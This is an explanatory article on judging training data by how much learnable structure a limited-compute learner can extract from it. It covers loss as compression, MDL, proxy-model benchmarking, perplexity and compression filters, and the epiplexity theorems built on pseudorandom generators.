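# Data selection versus model selection: judging training data by how much a learner can extract from it

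## Background: from choosing a model to choosing its training data

Data selection, in machine learning, means deciding what a model should learn from. A model is a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts a body of data well. Learning theorists have mostly taken the data as given and asked which model to fit to them. People who build large language models, which learn to predict text, have often already settled on a design and must decide which text, code or synthetic material to train it on with a limited amount of computing.

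There is little theory to help with that decision. In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues proposed a measure for it in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from a dataset, as opposed to the amount of randomness in it. The idea comes from an older tradition that treats learning as a form of compression.

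### A model's loss is a code length

A language model reads text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the model assigned probability p to the token that actually came, the surprisal of that token is log₂(1/p) bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0. The loss used in training is the average surprisal per token. Researchers who use natural logarithms report it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and some report perplexity, the exponential of the loss in nats.

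These are the same bits used to measure file sizes. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the surprisals of a text add up to the number of bits needed to store it so that anyone with the same model can recover it exactly. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, comes within a couple of bits of that total on long sequences. A model with a loss of 2 bits per token can therefore compress a million-token text to about two million bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining, the long first phase of training on a very large corpus, as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

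The equivalence between next-token prediction and compression holds for compressors that preserve order, meaning that inputs earlier in the ordering get earlier codewords. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that either can be built from the other with an error at most 2 larger. It also proves that the equivalence needs the order condition exactly when one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and most cryptographers believe they exist.

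Comparisons of loss usually keep the data fixed and vary the model. For example, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI models that the company had scored on one collection of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Since every model was scored on the same code, the drop reflects a change in the models. If one model were scored on 13 different datasets instead, the losses would be much harder to interpret.

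### Entropy and the shortest program

Part of any loss comes from the source of the data. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal under the source's true probabilities, H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, heads has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.469 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

No model can encode data in fewer bits, on average, than the entropy of its source. Grünwald calls this the information inequality in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. If the data come from a distribution P, a code based on any other distribution Q is longer in expectation than one based on P, and the expected extra length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For example, encoding a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time as if it were fair takes 0.531 more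 bits per flip than necessary. A model's loss is thus the entropy of the source plus a penalty for whatever the model has failed to learn. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so the loss alone does not show how large each part is.

Entropy is also a property of a source, not of any particular string. A fair coin is as likely to produce a thousand heads in a row as any other particular sequence of a thousand flips. Vitányi (2003), in *Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions*, points out that if a fair coin happens to produce only heads, a statistical method that correctly identifies the fair coin as the cause has drawn a bad inference from the evidence.

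Kolmogorov complexity, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov put forward in 1965, applies to individual objects. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits:

- The block 0001, repeated 2,500 times. A one-line loop prints it, so K is tiny.
- The record of 10,000 flips of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string will print it. At most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all strings can be shortened by more than k bits, so the chance of saving even 20 bits is below one in a million.
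- A random-looking string with about four times as many 0s as 1s. A code that gives the common symbol a short description shrinks it to around 7,200 bits.

The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No algorithm can compute K for every string, so statisticians work with narrower families of descriptions.

K has two worse problems as a measure of training data. It is largest for coin flips, from which there is nothing to learn. It also ignores running time, so a short program counts as a short description even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. For example, encrypted text may have a very short description (the plain text, the key and the cipher), but it looks like noise to a learner without the key.

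### Choosing a model with a two-part code

The classical problem is model selection. Given n points on a graph, some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through every one of them, and it usually predicts new points terribly, because it has fitted the noise. A straight line may miss the pattern altogether. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, settles the matter by counting bits. Describe the data x in two parts, first a hypothesis H and then the data encoded with the help of H, and choose the hypothesis that makes the total shortest:

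L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x|H) ]

A complicated hypothesis makes L(H) large, so it wins only if it shortens the second part by more than that.

Suppose somebody flips a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads. Three hypotheses compete.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the flips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The coin is fair | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The coin lands heads 90% of the time | about 5 | about 469 | about 474 |
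| The flips are exactly this sequence | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The biased coin gives a much shorter total description. With 500 heads, the extra parameter would have saved no bits in encoding the data and still added 5 bits to the total, so MDL would have selected the fair coin.

The hypothesis takes only about 5 bits because it states the proportion of heads approximately. The number of heads has 1,001 possible values, so stating it exactly would take log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. Most of that precision is unnecessary, since a hypothesis of 90.3% heads would lengthen the description of the flips by less than a tenth of a bit. Grünwald shows that it is better to allow only values spaced about 1/√n apart. With n = 1,000, that leaves about thirty values, and specifying one takes ½ log₂ n, or about 5 bits, give or take a small constant.

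The total length of a two-part code is fairly robust, but its division into model and data is less so, which matters for anyone who wants to use the hypothesis part as a measure in its own right. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) studies a code that states the exact number of heads, using about 10 bits, and then identifies which of the sequences with that many heads occurred. Stating the exact count shortens the second part to about 464 bits. The total is again about 474 bits, but the hypothesis part has doubled.

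Large neural networks raise a related difficulty, because the disk space their parameters take up is not a reliable measure of L(H). In *tufazip*, Tommy He (2026) compressed one billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million bytes, including the decoder and all the weights it starts from. The network that makes the predictions has 163 million parameters, which at two bytes each would fill 326 million bytes, about three times the size of the compressed file. He stored only a small starting network of 4.33 million bytes and trained the large one as it went through the text. The decoder repeats the same training steps, so it ends up with the same parameters without receiving them.

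### Turning the problem round

Data selection fixes the learner and compares datasets. Fixing the learner also means fixing its compute budget, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) allowed for training the model and running it. Finzi and colleagues adopt the usual rule of thumb that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N per token. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations in training. The same number of operations could train a model half the size on twice as many tokens.

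Finzi and colleagues describe their measure as the dual of MDL, which picks a model for fixed data, whereas their measure is meant to pick data for a fixed budget. A trainer wants data whose best description, within the budget, has a substantial model part. In the coin example, that part is 5 bits, and the other 469 bits are noise that no learner can use. Simply choosing the dataset with the shortest two-part code would not work, because it would select something like a million repetitions of the letter a.

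If the trainer knows what the model is for, none of this is strictly necessary. They can train one copy on each candidate dataset, test each copy on the task, and keep the best, though this may be expensive. Pretraining is different because the tasks come later. Finzi and colleagues note that researchers have applied models pretrained on text to robot control, formal theorem proving and time series forecasting.

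Such uses are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning the examples differ in kind from the training data. In-distribution performance is performance on new examples from the same source as the training data. For a model trained on records of chess games, predicting the moves of a new game is in-distribution, while estimating how far ahead White is in a given position is OOD. A trainer can measure in-distribution performance by setting some data aside, but has no corresponding test for tasks nobody has thought of yet. Finzi and colleagues argue that no suite of benchmarks is broad enough to stand in for those tasks.

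In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem. They hypothesize that data with more structure may lead a model to develop internal routines that it can reuse on a wider range of tasks. This kind of transfer could fail in particular cases because, as Finzi and colleagues stress, a model might learn a great deal of structure that is irrelevant to the task it is later used for.

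Final loss is a poor measure for comparing datasets, though it is the obvious one. A model trained on a constant string reaches zero loss almost at once, but it has learned only one symbol. If the data are fair coin flips, the model learns nothing and its loss stays at 1 bit per flip. Neither dataset is useful, even though the first gives the best possible loss and the second gives the worst possible for a binary string.

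Equal losses can mislead just as badly. In He's example, compressed Wikipedia comes to about 0.84 bits per byte. A billion-byte file in which each byte records one flip of a coin that lands heads 27% of the time would compress to nearly the same size, because each flip also has an entropy of about 0.84 bits. To reach this loss on the flips, a model only has to learn the probability of heads, whereas on Wikipedia it has to learn spelling, grammar and many facts. The loss measures how unpredictable the data remains after training, not how much the model had to learn.

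A trainer who wants better data can do three things:

- **Choose** among existing sources, for instance by deciding how much of a training mixture should be code, encyclopedia articles or general web pages.
- **Generate** new data, with a simple program or with another model.
- **Transform** data already in hand, for instance by putting the final position of a chess game before the moves that led to it.

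By the classical measures, generating and transforming data should add very little information. Applying a deterministic function f to data cannot raise the data's entropy, and it raises their Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of f. Order does not matter by these measures either, because learning X and then Y yields as much information as learning Y and then X: H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

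Finzi and colleagues contrast these results with AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm both have short descriptions, yet the trained network has megabytes of parameters. The theorems are still correct because they describe an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out everything AlphaZero learned directly from the rules.

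## How data are commonly scored: benchmark results, perplexity and compressibility

Some trainers score data by training small models on each candidate dataset and comparing the models' benchmark results. Others check how well an existing model predicts each document, or how far a file compresses. Three inputs help to show what these scores pick up:

- one line of text, copied thousands of times
- a list of random hashes, which are long strings of digits and letters with no pattern
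- the source code of an algorithm, such as a program that finds the shortest route through a road network

Finzi and colleagues give three similar examples. In their account, repetitive code contains little information of any kind, and a configuration file full of random keys and hashes contains plenty of information but almost nothing to learn. Only an algorithm's source code would lead a model to develop complex internal routines that might help with other tasks. A score that tracks learnable structure should therefore rank that code above the other two.

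### Benchmark results from small models

Since training a full-size model on every candidate dataset costs far too much, trainers use small "proxy" models instead:

1. Fix a small model design, its training settings and the number of training tokens.
2. Train one copy on each candidate dataset or mixture.
3. Test every copy on the same benchmarks.
4. Use the winning dataset for the large model, or repeat the exercise at several sizes and extrapolate.

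In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues measured how often this procedure picks the right dataset. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The datasets differed in their sources, strictness of deduplication, and quality filters. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better with the small models also did better with the billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

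Ranking 25 datasets with 150-million-parameter models picked the right winner in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, where guessing would give 50%. DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark for comparing filters of web text, had used this simple method. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the computing grows with the square of the model's size, and a 150-million-parameter run takes only about 2% of the computing of a billion-parameter run. Some of the roughly 60 wrong results are due to noise. For some datasets, billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed had scores with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks.

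Datasets can also be compared by extrapolating from models of several sizes. The usual approach fits a scaling law to each dataset's results, such as L(C) = A/C^α + E, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and A, α and E are fitted numbers. A second, S-shaped curve then converts the predicted loss into predicted accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach, and none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same amount of computing.

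Changing the score helped more. Accuracy records only whether the right answer gets the highest probability. If training raises the right answer from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, accuracy does not change, although the model has improved. Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the right answer instead. They correctly predicted more than 80% of the comparisons on several benchmarks, including exam questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval), with 0.01% of the target computing, about as much as it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model. Other tasks were much harder to predict. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only predictions from partly trained copies of the billion-parameter models themselves beat a trivial guess.

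Rankings can also depend on settings that have little to do with the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a filtered web corpus, one with duplicates removed more strictly. At one learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, the less strict version did better on both held-out loss and benchmarks, but at a slightly higher rate the stricter version did better.

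They explain such reversals by looking at a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

−η (v · g) + ½ η² (gᵀHg)

where g is the gradient of the loss on the training data, v is the gradient of the loss on the held-out text, and H describes how sharply the held-out loss curves. Suppose v · g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 10 for A and 2 for B. With η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. With η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07, so B looks better.

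Their remedy is to train the proxies with a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual. They tested it on 23 datasets, in a project of more than 20,000 training runs. They tuned the larger models separately for each dataset, as a real training team would. At the usual learning rates, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 (1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated). At rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92.

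This is a large improvement, but it also shows more clearly that the ranking depends on the choice of held-out text. At a tiny learning rate only the first term matters, and Wang and colleagues interpret that term as the similarity between the training data and the held-out text, as the network processes them. If a dataset has a lot of structure that the held-out text doesn't share, that structure would add little to the dataset's score. Both studies tested models only up to about a billion parameters, so neither shows how well the rankings hold for models hundreds of times larger.

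### Contamination, narrow tests and Goodhart's law

Benchmark scoring handles two of the three inputs well. A proxy trained only on a repeated line or on random hashes would do no better than chance on any sensible test, so the trainer would reject both. Whether the trainer keeps source code depends on which tests they run. None of the ten benchmarks in the main *DataDecide* comparison asks the model to write a program. A trainer who relied on those ten could throw out all the code without seeing scores drop, and would notice the problem only when someone needed the model to write a program.

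Contamination is a separate problem. If a dataset contains benchmark questions or close copies of them, a model trained on it can recall the answers without being able to work them out. This is arguably worse when comparing datasets than when comparing models, because a filter can score higher by letting more leaked questions through. A team that tries hundreds of filters and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick such a filter by accident.

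Even with no leaks, repeatedly selecting data against a fixed set of tests will favour data that suit those tests. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Some selection methods use benchmarks as a target by design. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects text during training, guided by passages from the training corpus that resemble benchmark material. It beat random selection by an average of 2.2% in accuracy across ten benchmarks. The gain may well reflect a better model, but we would expect a method steered towards benchmark-like text to do well on benchmarks, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that look nothing like them.

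One argument for benchmarks is that they measure what users want. A company that sells a coding assistant cares whether it writes working code, so a direct test of that is hard to improve on. A dataset of chess endgames might contain a lot of structure and still be useless to this company. A benchmark would show this, but a measure of structure alone would not. Some of the faults of benchmarks can also be fixed by writing new questions, keeping them private, and testing a wider range of skills.

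The reply succeeds whenever the trainer can name the tasks, which in pretraining is often impossible.

### Loss as a measure of models

Loss on unseen text is a broader test than a set of exam questions because it scores the model's prediction of every token. In a November 2026 post, Pachocki proposed it as a common measure for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own record as a first step. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

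Under the plan described in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in response. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

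There is decent evidence that loss tracks ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plots language models' average benchmark scores against the bits they use to encode each character of text, and fits a straight line. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that loss measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well OpenAI's figures still match the models' perceived performance.

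The match is far from perfect, because loss covers only pretraining. Companies then train their models further, for instance by rewarding them for correct solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (TheZvi, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses in OpenAI's record, although they are almost three years apart. In his view, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models.

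Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast benchmark scores rise when pretraining loss stays the same. It covers 19 open reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores would have risen roughly half as fast with no improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

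Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both have a loss of 2 bits per token, but one averages four characters per token and the other five. The first model's loss is 0.5 bits per character and the second's is 0.4, so the second is the better predictor. Measuring loss per character fixes this, and Ivanov makes a similar correction. Choosing which text to test on is harder. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object in *Paloma* that researchers usually report one figure for a held-out collection that mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark reports how well a model fits each of 546 domains. In Ivanov's data, however, losses on web text, code and miscellaneous material correlated strongly, and the choice among them did not change the main result.

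None of this makes loss a measure of data, because every loss includes the entropy of the source. When two models read the same text, that entropy cancels and only the penalties for what they have failed to learn remain:

loss(M₁) − loss(M₂) = penalty(M₁) − penalty(M₂)

When one model reads two datasets, A and B, the entropies stay in:

loss(A) − loss(B) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [penalty(A) − penalty(B)]

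A higher loss on dataset A might mean that a model can still learn more from it, or only that it is noisier. The proxy experiments avoid this problem by training a model on each dataset and scoring all the models on the same held-out text.

### Perplexity filters

A proxy experiment gives one score for a whole dataset. Sorting billions of individual web pages requires a method that takes much less compute per page, so trainers often run each page through a reference model, record its perplexity, and keep only the pages whose scores fall within a chosen range.

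RedPajama-V2, a large public collection of web text, comes with perplexity scores. The reference model is a very simple one that estimates the probability of each word from the four words before it, using counts from Wikipedia. Pages with low perplexity go into the "head" and "middle" groups, and the rest go into the "tail". Keeping only the first two groups selects pages that read somewhat like Wikipedia and removes a lot of broken markup and spam.

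Small neural networks can also select training data by perplexity. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, tested whether a small language model can choose a subset of a large text collection that improves a larger model, and reported benefits for more than one mixture of sources. In 2026, the *OPUS* paper still described perplexity pruning as simple and competitive.

Whether to keep text with low or high perplexity is less clear. A filter based on Wikipedia favours low perplexity. *OPUS* also describes an early and widely used family of methods that favours examples with high loss or perplexity, on the grounds that a model can learn more from text it cannot yet predict. Both arguments are reasonable, but each fails on one of the three inputs. Selecting for low perplexity lets in the repeated line, because a neural model predicts it almost perfectly after the first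 few copies, while selecting for high perplexity lets in the hashes, which no model can predict.

Keeping only a middle band of scores excludes both the hashes and the repeated line, but it may also exclude the source code, whose score depends on the reference model. A model built from Wikipedia word counts gives brackets and variable names nearly as low a probability as hashes, so the code probably ends up in the tail. The same program may be so predictable under a model trained on a great deal of code that it falls near the repeated line. The score measures how well a document fits a particular reference model, and it cannot show whether text is hard to predict because it is unfamiliar or because it is random.

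### Compressibility

Compression programs such as gzip can score data without a reference model. Gzip replaces a string that has occurred recently with a pointer to the earlier copy, and gives frequent characters shorter codes. The compressed size divided by the original size is a quick measure of redundancy. It catches boilerplate and copied passages well, which waste training compute.

The repeated line compresses to well under 1% of its size. Hashes are usually written with 16 different characters, each of which carries 4 bits but takes up 8 in an ordinary text file. They therefore shrink to about half their size, and no program can do better on average. Source code falls in between, since it repeats names and phrases but keeps introducing new material.

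A file can have a middling compression ratio without containing anything worth learning, so a middling ratio does not reliably identify good data. For example, a file of a million characters might be half copies of one line and half random hashes. The copies compress to almost nothing and the hashes to about 250,000 bytes, so the whole file compresses to about a quarter of its size. Plenty of ordinary source code compresses by a similar amount.

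Shuffling the words of a novel makes it compress less well, so a rule that rewards poor compression would score the shuffled copy above the original, even though shuffling destroys the grammar and the plot. Finzi and colleagues give the equivalent example of a picture of an animal, which contains shapes and textures that a model can learn. Putting the pixels in random order produces an image with high entropy but nothing useful to learn.

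*Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* tested whether a large language model could be trained directly on text compressed by a smaller one, which would let it take in more text for the same computing. With standard arithmetic coding, the larger model could not readily learn from the compressed text, even though a decoder could have recovered every word. The researchers then cut the text into blocks that each compress to the same number of bits. Models learned from this version, and larger ones did better. They beat models trained on raw bytes by a wide margin, though their perplexity was worse than that of models of the same parameter count trained on ordinary tokens. The underlying text was the same throughout, but the encoding greatly affected how easily a model could find its structure.

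## Defining learnable structure for a learner with limited computation

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are both highest for coin flips because they count every bit needed to reproduce the data, including bits that only record chance. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi, 2004) separates such bits from meaningful ones, using a record of observations of the night sky as an example. A short description of that record would contain the laws of gravity and the particular values to put into them. The paper treats the laws as meaningful information and the values as accidental.

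A measure of learnable structure should count only the regularities in the data. Earlier measures were meant to do this for an observer with unlimited computing power, and epiplexity adapts the idea to a learner with a time limit.

### Sophistication

The closest ancestor of epiplexity is sophistication, which Moshe Koppel defined in 1988. In the simplest version, the sophistication of a string x is

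soph(x) = min over S of { K(S) : K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c }

The model S is a set of strings that contains x, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the set. Given the list, specifying a member by its position takes log₂|S| bits. The condition is that no description of x is shorter than this by c bits or more, where c is a small allowance. If a much shorter description existed, x would have some feature that most members of S lack, so S would be an incomplete account of x. Vitányi calls a string that meets this condition typical of the set.

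Grünwald's three strings of 10,000 bits show how this works:

- For the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, S can contain that string and nothing else. A tiny program lists it.
- For the coin flips, S can be the set of all 10,000-bit strings, which also has a tiny program.
- For the string with four times as many 0s as 1s, the set of all strings is too broad, because a position in it takes 10,000 bits and the string has a description of about 7,200. The set of strings with exactly the same number of 1s does work. Its program has to include that number, which takes at most 14 bits.

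All three strings have low sophistication, although their Kolmogorov complexities range from almost nothing to about 10,000 bits. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) defines sophistication as the number of bits in a near-minimal program that must be "interesting code" rather than random data.

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's effective complexity (1996) also aims to separate structure from randomness. A related measure, Charles Bennett's logical depth (1988), counts the steps that a nearly shortest program takes to print a string. A sequence of coin flips is shallow because its program just copies it out. Later work showed that depth and sophistication are equivalent if the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function, is used to convert between steps and bits.

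None of these measures is much use for judging training data. No algorithm can compute sophistication, and Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) note in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that even approximating it requires solving two linked search problems, one over models and one over ways to specify x given the model. It is also hard to show that a particular string has high sophistication. Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L, and the same is true of sophistication. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases, whereas leading AI models contain terabytes.

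The more basic problem is that sophistication, like Kolmogorov complexity, ignores running time. A blog post by kothasuhas, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can list them by trying every string of symbols, so by this standard all of provable mathematics has very little structure. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about two fluids mixing, where the swirls look complicated but a computer with unlimited resources could reproduce them from the laws of motion and suitable starting conditions. Some strings still have high sophistication, but the running time of their best programs grows faster than any computable function of the sophistication, so no real learner could use the structure they contain.

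### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

Cryptographers have a theory, based on one-way functions, of what looks random to an observer with limited computing power. Quanta Magazine (2022) recounts how, about fifty years ago, cryptographers showed that a single one-way function is enough to build provably secure ciphers. The usual candidate for a one-way function is multiplying two large primes. A computer can multiply them in an instant, but no known method on ordinary computers can recover large enough primes from their product in a feasible time.

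Formally, a function f is one-way if a fast algorithm computes f(x) from x, but every fast algorithm A nearly always fails to go back:

Pr[ A(f(x)) is an input that f maps to f(x) ] < negl(n)

The probability is over random n-bit inputs x. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial time), and negl(n) is a quantity that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every c.

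A pseudorandom generator G stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from n truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage ε(k). Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to being unpredictable, meaning that no fast algorithm given the bits so far can guess the next one noticeably better than chance. JAX, a machine learning library, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. A sorting program can't run measurably slower on numbers from a generator that meets this definition than on truly random ones, because its running time could then be used to distinguish the two.

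Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, was refuted in October 2026. This does not overturn the assumption that one-way functions exist, because the new algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) takes longer than polynomial time.

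The assumption is closely linked to compression. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem of Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass about Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. One-way functions exist exactly when every fast algorithm gets Kᵗ wrong on a noticeable share of random strings. So if cryptography is possible, a string may have a short, fast program that no practical method can find.

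### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues define their two measures for a random variable X whose values are strings of n bits. In machine learning, X stands for an entire dataset, usually many independent examples from one source. They consider every program P that can do two things within T(n) steps:

- state the probability that it gives to any particular n-bit string
- generate random strings with those same probabilities

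The probabilities must add up to 1. Among these programs, P* is the one that gives the shortest two-part code:

P* = argmin over P of { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with that program. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest of them. The two parts of the winning code are the two measures:

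epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

This is the two-part code from MDL with a limit on the program's running time. Time-bounded entropy is never below the Shannon entropy, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and P*. Some of that excess may come from patterns that no program can exploit within that limit, and some from patterns that take more bits to describe than they save.

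The total, S_T + H_T, is at most n plus a constant, because a short program that gives every string the same probability is always available. Allowing more time never increases the total, but it can move bits in either direction between S_T and H_T.

Suppose n is a million bits. Three simple sources come out as follows, with "constant" meaning the length of some short fixed program.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
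| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random bits | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | constant |
| 0101… or 1010…, each half the time | 1 | a few bits at most | constant |
| Pseudorandom bits from a random 256-bit seed | at most 256 | about 1,000,000 | constant |

For uniform bits, the total is at most n plus a constant, and the data part is at least the entropy, n, so the program part is at most a constant. For the alternating string, a short program gives probability 1/2 to each of the two possible strings, so both parts are small.

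A fast program can generate pseudorandom strings by picking a seed and running G. But to compute the probability of a given string, it would have to determine whether any seed produces that string, and a program that could do this quickly would break the generator. So the best a fast program can do is treat the bits as random.

### Theorem 9: pseudorandom data has almost no structure

Finzi and colleagues prove this for all polynomial time limits. If G stretches k bits into n with advantage at most ε(k), then

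n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c

S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k)

where U_k is a uniformly random seed and c is a constant. Since n is at most a fixed power of k, the term nε(k) shrinks towards zero as the seed gets longer.

The proof turns any good model into an attack on the generator. The attack tests whether a fast model P encodes a string in at most n − t bits. Because P's probabilities add up to 1, at most a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of all strings can pass, which is one in 1,024 for t = 10. The generator's output can pass only ε(k) more often than random strings do, because otherwise the test would tell them apart. Summing over all values of t shows that the model saves at most about 1 + nε(k) bits on average. The data part therefore takes up nearly all of the n bits, leaving almost nothing for the program.

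This source has at most k bits of Shannon entropy, and each output has time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of at most about k, because the seed and the generator together form a short, fast program. The theorem's answer is the sensible one for training data, since a learner without the seed sees noise and learns nothing from it.

The seed's randomness matters because if X were one fixed output of G, a program of about k bits could contain the seed and reproduce the whole string.

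### Theorem 10: how much structure the theory can guarantee

The three sources in the table all have very low epiplexity, so it is natural to ask whether anything has a lot of it. Theorem 10 gives a partial answer. If one-way functions exist, then there is a sequence of random variables X_n, over strings of n bits, with

S_Poly(X_n) = Ω(log n)

which means that the epiplexity eventually exceeds some fixed multiple of log n. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key that fast algorithms cannot tell from a table of random values:

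1. Fix a key of m bits. Let X be a random m-bit input followed by the function's output on it, about 4m bits. The whole string has n ≈ 5m bits.
2. A program that contains the key can calculate the output, so it only has to encode the input. Its total is about m bits for the key and m for the input, or 2m altogether. Treating everything as random would take 5m.
3. Only about 2m programs have log₂ m bits or fewer. Each of them can compete with the program in step 2 for only a negligible share of keys, because otherwise it would amount to an attack on the function.
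4. Together, these short programs therefore fail for nearly every key. For such a key, P* has more than log₂ m bits.

This is a very weak guarantee. For a trillion bits of data, log₂ n is about 40, and doubling the data adds only one bit. By contrast, Finzi and colleagues use published scaling laws for text to estimate that epiplexity grows roughly as the 0.715 power of the number of tokens when computing is plentiful, so doubling the data multiplies it by about 1.64. They acknowledge this gap.

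Even a biased coin can match the theorem's growth of order log n, because stating its bias to a useful precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (Grassberger, 2012) counts such growth as a weakness of sophistication, which diverges like log N even in rather simple situations where a system depends on the exact value of one real number.

The logarithm comes from the counting in step 3. Ordinary one-way functions guarantee only that each program's share of keys is negligible, which is enough to rule out a polynomial number of programs. If the share were as small as 2^(−√m), the same argument would rule out every program of up to about ½√m bits, and the guarantee would be a power law instead of a logarithm. That requires a stronger assumption, and it still wouldn't be a result about text. The evidence for high epiplexity in natural data comes from measurements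 with neural networks, and nobody has proved that a much shorter program could not do as well. Finzi and colleagues accept that one might exist, such as a simulation of basic physics, but expect it to need more computing than any physical observer could have.

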